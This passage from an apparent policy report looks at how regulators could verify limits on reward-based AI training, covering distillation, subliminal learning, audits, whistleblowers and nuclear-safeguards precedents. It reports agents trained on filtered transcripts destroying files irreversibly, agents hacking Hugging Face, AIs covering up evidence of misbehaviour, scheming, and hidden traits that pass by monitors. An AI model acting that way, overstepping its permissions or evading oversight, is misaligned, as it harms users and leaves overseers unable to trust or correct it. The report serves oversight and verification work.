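R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, so the student came within about seven points of a far larger model. The gap between distillation and direct reinforcement learning is not constant, since it depends partly on how well DeepSeek ran the reinforcement learning. The two methods reached similar mathematics scores in the pair of models that Zhu and colleagues later compared. Even equal scores would be a problem for a rule on rewards, because the student gets the benefit of reinforcement learning without any appearing in its own training record.

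The student's training would add very little to a compute ledger. DeepSeek's examples average about 5,355 tokens and total about 4.3 billion. At 6 operations per parameter per token, one pass with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, which the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in 21 seconds.

Whether these students received an outcome reward depends on how the term is defined. A rule that counts selection by final result as an outcome reward would cover the 600,000 reasoning examples. But almost all of them are one question and one answer. If an action ends when the model receives a response from its environment, each of those is one action long, and a limit on episodes above 50 actions would not apply to them.

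A student trained on a teacher's 200-action transcripts would be a harder case. If the developer used every transcript, including the failures, it would not have selected any by outcome, but the student would still learn to copy habits that the teacher had acquired from outcome rewards.

### What passes from teacher to student

DeepSeek's scores are good evidence that skill transfers, and its account of R1 suggests that a style of reasoning can too. DeepSeek trained an earlier model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, and that model tended to write "we" in its reasoning or avoid pronouns. For R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand reasoning traces rewritten in a conversational first person before starting reinforcement learning, and R1 used "I" more often.

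Style matters to a verifier because a student might inherit reasoning that monitors cannot interpret. Redwood Research's reviewer thought this kind of inheritance might plausibly have affected OpenAI's models more than the accidental grading of their chains of thought did. One reader of the review replied that fine-tuning on chains of thought from any model might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice.

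Dispositions, such as a tendency to pursue reward, are harder to trace because the training text may show no sign of them. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
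2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it sometimes names cats far more often than before.

The original explanation requires teacher and student to share an origin. As *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) summarises it, a student that starts close enough to the teacher will acquire the teacher's trait. The reasoning is easiest to follow for one small training step. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small change Δ. Its outputs then differ from the starting model's by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's, measured by squared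 error, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and Δ is

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which cannot be negative. Whatever the text is about, imitating the teacher never moves the student away from it to a first approximation, and usually moves it closer. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so this guarantee no longer holds.

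In most experiments, a shared origin matters, but the results conflict on whether it is essential. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between the Qwen and OLMo model families in either direction. For example, after training on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats, the Qwen student named cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0%.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between models with different origins, though it was much weaker. They ran thousands of experiments with small models, mostly of 160 million parameters, and counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The last column gives those students' typical increase in the probability of naming the animal.

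| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of only LoRA's added matrices. It also depended on context. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same standing instruction as the training, but in only 12.9% with no instruction, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Tang and colleagues disagree about LoRA, because they saw transfer in a small model after training all its weights.

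A verifier might also test for the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model's preference for a related trait can rise more than its preference for the teacher's trait.

### From favourite animals to agents

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied a trait closer to a tendency to act badly than a preference for cats is. They fine-tuned a teacher to delete files and accounts when milder actions were available. The teacher then wrote 400 transcripts of harmless tasks, such as listing directories. The researchers discarded every transcript that mentioned deletion and used the rest to train students built on the same base model.

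On ambiguous tasks, these students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Individual training runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. Part of the increase was a general side effect of distillation, but that side effect did not appear in a more realistic test where agents could investigate before acting. In that test, the students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

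Even this result provides little evidence about long-horizon agency. The teacher learned its habit from 150 fine-tuning examples, but the rule concerns habits learned from rewards. Episodes in the realistic test lasted at most eight turns. Dang and colleagues found a smaller effect on longer shell tasks (7.7% against 0%), but that habit was a preference for one overly permissive setting and required no planning. DeepSeek's students cannot provide the missing evidence either, because the company had not yet applied large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering.

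The missing experiment would train a teacher on the final results of long episodes, distil it into a student, and measure whether the student works towards distant rewards. It could check whether the student writes trivial tests like those in the *MONA* experiment. Until someone runs this experiment, a regulator can be fairly confident that distillation passes on skill, but can only guess whether it passes on reward-seeking over hundreds of actions.

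### Where a rule could draw the line

In ordinary distillation, a developer collects a teacher model's outputs and fine-tunes a student on them. The student can gain the teacher's skills this way, which is by itself a reason for a rule to cover distillation. Otherwise the rule would restrict how a developer creates a capability but leave the developer free to copy it. The rule could cover a student if its developer knowingly used transcripts of more than 50 actions from a teacher rewarded for the outcomes of episodes that long. It would exempt a chatbot that learned only translation from the same teacher.

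Subliminal learning is an objection to drawing the line by content, because harmless transcripts can pass a harmful habit from teacher to student. The evidence for this is strongest when the two models share their starting weights, so for those pairs the rule could count every output of the teacher. A developer could easily apply this test, since it knows which base model it used.

The line should probably be stricter for distillation on the student's own samples, known as on-policy distillation. Here the student writes the text, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token. In one version, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the company Thinking Machines Lab, the student receives a reward for every token:

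rₜ = log p_T(yₜ) − log p_S(yₜ)

where p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token yₜ. The log would show a separate score for each token and no test results. If each score affects only its own token, the training horizon looks as short as it can be. But the teacher may favour opening a certain file first because, in its own training, doing so led to passing tests 200 actions later.

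In this role the teacher is a grader, so a rule about where a grader's labels come from would already cover it. Exempting small datasets would be unwise, because in experiments by Tang and colleagues, a few hundred texts, each used several times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 texts.

Pretraining on web text needs different treatment, because a rule that applied to any training on model output would cover almost every model pretrained on recent web pages. DeepSeek, for example, says that it used no synthetic data to pretrain R1's base model, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

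A rule based on purpose would avoid this. Text would count if the developer generated it, or bought or selected it because a model had written it. Text that turned up in a general collection of web pages would not count, unless the developer had searched those pages for agent transcripts. A verifier would apply the rule by examining purchase records and the code that filters the data.

A cut-off date would be easier to check. DeepSeek used one when it wanted a base model that had not seen reasoning traces. It chose a 7-billion-parameter model released in August 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. But a cut-off date can only exempt base models released before it, so it would become less useful every year.

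A cutoff date might be a better way to limit how many earlier generations of models a rule considers. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek have all trained models on outputs from earlier ones, so a rule with no limit would eventually cover all their products. The rule could instead count only teacher models whose own rewarded training took place after it came into force.

### Records of data and ancestry

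To apply any of these lines, a verifier needs to know where the training text came from. A useful record would include which checkpoint generated each text, the prompt it was given and how the developer selected the text. If the developer saved *TOPLOC* fingerprints while the teacher generated the text, a verifier with access to the teacher could confirm that the text came from it.

Reading the text cannot replace these records. Dang and colleagues had a language model audit the transcripts, but the deletion habit still transferred. They warn that checking examples one at a time can miss a pattern that the filter creates across the dataset.

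Testing the teacher would not be enough either, so the verifier would need the teacher's training records as well as the student's. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that expressed a preference for bears. Moving the relevant sentences from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher's preference about as strong but substantially reduced how much of it passed to the student.

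A declaration of lineage would list every model that contributed weights or outputs. R1's would include the base model that supplied its starting weights; R1-Zero, which generated the first reasoning traces; and DeepSeek-V3, which helped rewrite those traces and judged some later answers. A verifier can check fairly well whether one model's weights came from another's, because related models usually have similar weights. Training on another model's outputs leaves no such direct match, so an omitted teacher would be much harder to discover.

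### Statistical tests for distillation

Researchers have had some success detecting that a language model helped prepare a student model's training data. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Refinement Provenance Inference*, ask whether a developer fine-tuned a model on an original prompt or on a version rewritten by another language model. They give the model a prompt and its reference answer, then record the probability it assigns to each token, that token's rank, and the gap between the model's top two predictions. To learn which patterns indicate rewriting, they fine-tune a second model from the same base on a known mixture of original and rewritten prompts.

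Yin and colleagues report strong results on mathematics and programming, even when a different model rewrote the prompts. Because the test works across rewriters, it does not identify which one the developer used, which limits what it can reveal about lineage. The auditor also needs the base model and the model's token probabilities, and must already know that the example was in the training data. The researchers rewrote only prompts, so their experiments do not show whether the test could detect answers or agent transcripts copied from a teacher.

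The results from Tang and colleagues give rough error rates for a test based on inherited preferences. A verifier who treated any student above every control as distilled would catch 97% of students that were copies of the teacher's base model, but only 14% of those with a different architecture. In both cases, chance alone would rarely put more than about 4% of students above every control. Even these rates assume that the verifier knows which preference to look for and can train suitable controls, which would be difficult with a commercial model.

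General tests for whether a model trained on particular examples are weaker still, since those in *WildTrace* barely beat guessing.

A positive result would also be hard to interpret. If a model resembles ChatGPT, its developer may have distilled ChatGPT or collected web pages full of ChatGPT's answers, as DeepSeek says it did. These would be hard to tell apart with a statistical test, but a rule based on purpose would treat them very differently.

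### The 2026 disputes over access logs

When the teacher belongs to another company, that company has logs of who used it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

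Anthropic said it identified the developers from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

If accurate, these claims are strong evidence that the developers collected Claude's outputs on a large scale. They are weaker evidence about training, because the logs cannot show which exchanges a developer kept, which model it trained on them or whether it selected them by outcome. Anthropic also described its evidence without publishing the logs, so outsiders could not check the attribution.

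Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to grade answers against rubrics, which would make Claude a grader for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. Logs of those requests would contain the exact text Claude was asked to score. They could show how long the episodes were and whether the grader saw their final results, which no test of the finished model can currently reveal. A verifier would still have to confirm that DeepSeek used the scores in training.

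OpenAI had made similar accusations earlier that month in a letter to a US House committee. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's claim that Chinese companies now combine synthetic data with "reinforcement-style preference optimisation". According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, OpenAI had explained its allegations in less detail than Anthropic had. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on them when CNN published Liu's *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026).

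The accusers are also competitors with a stake in the outcome. Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it had long supported. Computer Weekly points out that the American companies are themselves widely accused of training on other people's data without permission.

In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a Chinese company's research institute, who said that distillation was common across the industry and that the accusations were meant to hold back China's progress. Both points could be true and the extraction could still have happened. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper's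 request for comment.

A promise not to distil is just as difficult to confirm. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance's founder barred its researchers from distilling rival models and accepted that progress would be slower. Anthropic did not accuse ByteDance of distillation, which fits the report, but one company's logs cannot show what ByteDance did with other companies' models.

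A verifier could also search the accused developer's training data for text in the teacher's logs. Exact matches would show that the developer had stored the teacher's outputs, and its training records could show whether it trained on them. Both companies would have to cooperate, and they would probably be in different countries. The search would not help when a developer distils its own model, because the only access logs would then be the developer's own.

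## Insiders, whistleblowers and auditors with inside access

Even when a developer holds the only logs of a distillation, some of its employees know which transcripts they used. They may also know things that are missing from the declared records. For example, an engineer may know that run 15 took place, and on which cluster, although the declaration stops at run 14.

Staff can also explain records that a verifier already has. Suppose a log shows five consecutive episodes of 40 actions each on the same repair. The engineer who configured them can say whether they were separate tasks or one task of 200 actions that the team divided to stay under a limit. A colleague may know that a grader labelled "step quality" learned its scores from test results.

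A verifier can check an employee's report against other evidence. If the employee names run 15, for example, the verifier can ask for its checkpoints and look at the cluster's power readings for the week of the run. This check matters because honest employees make mistakes. If each of 2,000 employees had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a run that the rule allowed, the chance of at least one false report would be 86%.

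### The chance that someone reports

If n people know of a violation and each would report it with probability p, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all of them stay silent. The values of p below are only illustrative.

| People who know | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | over 99.9% |
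| 200 | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

On these figures, a secret shared by 200 people is hard to keep even if each is very unlikely to talk. But the formula assumes they decide independently, and colleagues hear the same rumours and answer to the same managers. Suppose that in half of all companies each informed employee has a 10% chance of reporting, and in the other half nobody would report. The average p is still 5%, but the chance of a report from a group of 50 is about 50% instead of 92%, and a larger group would barely raise that chance.

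People may also leave reporting to someone else. If each person's chance of reporting fell from 20% in a group of five to 2% in a group of 50, the chance of at least one report would drop slightly, from 67% to 64%.

The number of people who know about a violation may be much smaller than the number who worked on the run. To recognise a violation, an employee has to know both how the run was rewarded and what the developer declared. An engineer who sets up long episodes with a test suite as the grader will see nothing wrong if she has never read the rule. When Anthropic's graders received the chain of thought by accident, apparently nobody noticed, so nobody could have reported it. A developer could easily increase the number of employees able to recognise a violation by showing its declaration to everyone who works on training.

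Automation reduces the number of insiders who could report (n). Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions a report that Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development significantly. If agents write the environments, launch the runs and read the logs, work that once took 50 people might take five. If each person has a 5% chance of reporting (p), the chance of at least one report would fall from 92% to 23%. The agents' transcripts could replace some of the lost testimony, but the developer would hold them. METR, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, warned in October that AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, according to its *Updates*.

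### Reprisals and the OpenAI dismissals

The value of p depends heavily on what employees expect to happen to them afterwards. When the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports. That May, OpenAI removed clauses that had required employees to stay silent and had let the company revoke stock options already granted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

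A more recent dispute concerns contact with outside evaluators. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that two of them had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to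 outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three also wrote to OpenAI's safety committees. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes their claim that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

In a reply printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also agreed with the letter that the industry must preserve the ability to monitor models, and said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

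OpenAI has not identified the information it says the researchers mishandled, and they say they were never told, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Other employees may be deterred either way. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. Even on OpenAI's account, an employee who talks to evaluators risks dismissal for misjudging what is sensitive, and reward design is among a developer's most closely guarded secrets. If such fears lowered each person's chance of reporting, p, from 5% to 1%, the chance of a report from 50 people would drop from 92% to 39%.

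### Whether the law protects someone who reports a broken pledge

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report problems at developers of the most compute-intensive models. Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act.

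A broken training pledge could fall under the second of these conditions. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and it prohibits materially false statements about compliance. If a developer pledged in its framework never to use outcome rewards on long episodes, the act would probably protect an employee who reported such a run. If the pledge appeared only in a blog post, the employee might have to argue that the run itself created a catastrophic danger, which would be difficult because the pledge is mainly a precaution.

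California's AI act may not cover an engineer who builds environments. The state's general whistleblower statute would help, since it protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law. The AI act protects reports to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority over the problem, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR.

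The EU's AI Act extends the EU whistleblower directive to infringements of the act from August 2026. The directive protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff. If an employer takes action against someone who has made a report, it has to prove that it had justified reasons other than the report. But the report must concern a breach of law. A false description of training in documents that the AI Act requires would probably qualify, while a broken voluntary promise might not.

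US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill covered reports of violations of federal law and of failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. An employee who reported a broken pledge would be covered only if they could point to such a law or danger. Existing securities law also protects people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission that a company has misled its investors. A developer might have misled investors if it advertised a training limit to them while ignoring it.

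### What auditors can establish at each level of access

An auditor doesn't have to wait for someone to come forward, but what the auditor can learn depends on the access the developer grants. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this access into access to the model, information about it, and time. Access to the model ranges from "black-box" (sending prompts and reading answers) to "white-box" (examining the internal calculations and fine-tuning the model). That range suits tests of what a model can do, but information matters more for checking a rule on rewards, because even full access to the weights doesn't reveal what the grader scored.

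Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) comes closer to what such a rule needs. Apollo tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. It fears that a model might show signs of scheming midway through training and hide them by the end, so it wants outsiders to examine the training itself. Its proposal includes testing intermediate checkpoints, inspecting training data, and reviewing how the developer responded to problems during the run.

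| Access | What it could establish about rewards |
|---|---|
| Model outputs | Habits that suggest a kind of reward, without showing their cause |
| Weights | Possibly that the developer used reinforcement learning, if an earlier checkpoint is available |
| Intermediate checkpoints | When a habit appeared, and so which stretch of training to inspect |
| Environments, graders, rollouts and training code | Reward type and horizon in the runs the auditor sees |
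| Records of decisions during training | Why the developer changed a grader or restarted a run |
| Staff interviews | The purpose of a grader, the meaning of a log, and leads to undeclared runs |
| Embedding for months | Whether daily work matches the declaration |

Records of training decisions are easy to overlook. Apollo argues that if a developer repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by adding examples of nicer reasoning, the result becomes hard to distinguish from training against the reasoning directly. Inspecting any single grader would not reveal this, but reviewing the decision records could. Such a review could also show that a team replaced a step-by-step grader with one trained on final results after progress stalled.

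The main obstacle is secrecy. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit in a few sentences, such as an algorithm. A developer can protect bulk secrets by keeping the auditor's analysis on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves them. It has to rely on non-disclosure agreements to protect short secrets, because an auditor cannot unlearn them. Reward design is often a short secret. As a compromise, Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

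### The terms of an investigation at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research received unusually deep access to OpenAI's records in 2026, when they examined the Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The three investigators spent two days at OpenAI's offices and then returned twice, for a total of six days. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chains of thought. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them computing credits, of which they used roughly $400,000.

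The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. The parties agreed on seven questions in advance, including one added at OpenAI's request. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose during training, so it did not test what a rule on rewards would require.

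Talking with staff helped the investigators understand how OpenAI had selected the data. During their second visit, OpenAI told them that it had chosen the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts found with a much simpler search, which were meant to include every agent that had used a particular message board. A verifier who receives a folder of rollouts should ask how they were selected, because the files don't show this.

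Wijk and colleagues also checked whether the transcripts were complete. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. A verifier could check declared training runs in a similar way, by sampling checkpoints from a storage system and asking which run produced each one. The test requires two records made for different purposes, and in this case OpenAI supplied both.

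OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a broad description of the scope and terms. The investigators could state at the top whether important redactions remained, and they reported none beyond those noted in the text.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators, who would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made its pledge on 12 September. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

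By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. These exclusions don't obviously cover graders or the code that assigns credit, so METR could in principle check compliance with a rule on rewards. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

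On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run |
| Apollo Research | Whether training encouraged models to subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | Checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions, for a team of six over four months |
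| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results, for six weeks |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Model internals, during training runs |

The METR and Apollo assessments come closest to checking rewards. METR should be able to see the episode lengths in the largest run, and Apollo will publish a report on training incentives. But forbidden training might take place in a small run, and neither assessment aims to establish that OpenAI has disclosed every run. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is what verifying a training pledge would involve.

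Critics say these terms fall well short of the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such arrangements yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

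These limits matter most for undeclared runs. An employee who wanted to tell Apollo about run 15 might first have to become known to OpenAI, which would probably lower p. Apollo could then publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited the conclusions. The three dismissed researchers also said the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide.

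### Funding, independence and capacity

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that funding standards are unsettled and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

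METR shows that an evaluator can work without fees. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, and announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. But it accepts access and free use of models from developers, and a developer that disliked its findings could withdraw both. A legal duty to admit auditors would remove much of that leverage.

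The companies also choose who examines them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of its content. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Evaluators can reply that they have the right to disclose limits and disputed redactions. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. With these terms, readers can tell when to discount a report, but they still don't see the missing evidence. The terms may work better for a rule on rewards than for a general safety review, because an auditor can report a breach of a declared limit without describing the grader.

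Developers have their own reason to be cautious about giving auditors inside access, since an auditor who works with several companies may carry ideas from one to another or be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

Even a trusted auditor may lack the time and staff. Wijk and colleagues had so many records that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. They also used an OpenAI model for this work and could not rule out that it had misled them. Charnock and colleagues add that the developer's staff have to prepare secure access and supervise visitors. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation.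 Apollo argues that auditors can spread their expertise across several developers and work during training, so a review need not delay a release.

Checking graders would take less time than reconstructing a complicated incident. Six auditors could check the 441 grader versions in the earlier example in about a week, at half an hour per version, if the graders were ordinary code and not trained models.

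## Precedents from nuclear safeguards and drug manufacturing

Outside inspectors have checked production histories for decades in nuclear safeguards and drug manufacturing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reconstructs how much uranium and plutonium a state has produced, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines how factories make medicines. Both agencies have exposed false accounts of past production and have had disputes over access like those that evaluators now have with AI developers.

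### Material accounts, seals and wider access

The IAEA's basic method is material accounting. For each plant and period, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A perfect account would come to zero, but some material sticks in pipes and every instrument has some error. If a plant extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel, a measurement uncertainty of 1% amounts to 80 kg. The IAEA assumes that about 8 kg could be enough for a bomb. An annual balance could not reveal a loss that small, just as a compute ledger can miss a small training run.

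Seals and cameras help cover the time between measurements. An intact seal indicates that nobody has opened a container since inspectors measured its contents, and a camera records whether anyone moved it. This equipment needs servicing. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993), North Korea agreed in August 1993 to admit inspectors only to replace tapes and batteries, and the inspectors left after completing only part of their work.

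These methods mainly cover material that the state has declared. In 1997, the IAEA introduced the voluntary Model Additional Protocol to look for undeclared activity. A state that adopts it reports on more of its nuclear industry, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples. In *Statement by A S. Minty, Governor for South Africa*, the country's representative on the IAEA's board acknowledged the extra work of keeping this information up to date.

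The IAEA can also demand a "special inspection" when ordinary access is not enough. Kelley (2023), who took part in weapons inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, argues in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the agency has in practice forfeited this right by almost never using it. He names two exceptions, one of which is North Korea. He explains that the IAEA prefers informal visits because a formal demand can cause a diplomatic crisis.

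### North Korea's mismatched plutonium

In May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. It said the plutonium came from a few damaged fuel rods, which it had processed in a single campaign in 1990. IAEA inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers had handled the purified plutonium.

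Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, describes three contradictions in the results. The first concerned dates. Plutonium-241 gradually decays into americium-241, and chemical separation removes the americium already present. The amount of americium therefore indicates how long ago someone purified the plutonium. If t is the time since separation, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is approximately

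e^(λt) − 1

where λ is the decay rate, about 0.048 per year. The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If all the plutonium had come from one campaign in 1990, samples taken in 1992 should have given similar ages. Instead, they pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The second contradiction was between the plutonium and the waste. If both came from the same fuel, they should have contained the same proportions of plutonium isotopes, but the share of plutonium-240 differed. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared them to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993). There had to be other waste that matched the declared plutonium, and other plutonium that matched the declared waste.

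The third was that the fuel had been irradiated for longer than North Korea claimed, which implied that it contained more plutonium. North Korea replied that old waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how irradiation varied within the reactor. Albright reports that some US and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the measurements from the glove boxes.

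The isotopes showed that North Korea's declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium it had left out. The undeclared amount might have been grams from a research reactor or kilograms from the larger one. Albright estimated that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kg, but warned that estimates could be too high because nobody wanted to underestimate the danger.

Inspectors could have settled the question by examining the waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no larger than a fist, but Blix said that each kilogram separated leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite pictures showed two likely storage sites. At one, North Korea had covered the ground with earth and planted trees. The other was a building that appeared to have one storey when inspectors visited in September 1992, but earlier pictures showed a lower storey that had since been hidden with soil.

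North Korea insisted that both sites were military and refused to let inspectors take samples there. The IAEA formally requested a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it later suspended the withdrawal. In April, the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement (*Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1993).

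The IAEA still hoped to reconstruct the reactor's history by measuring a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the core. The measurements would have shown whether the fuel had been there since 1986. In spring 1994, North Korea unloaded the reactor quickly and refused to let inspectors select the rods. It later offered samples from the storage pond, but the IAEA declined because nobody could tell by then where in the core each rod had been. A verifier of AI training would have a similar problem with a folder of rollouts that were no longer labeled with the checkpoints that produced them.

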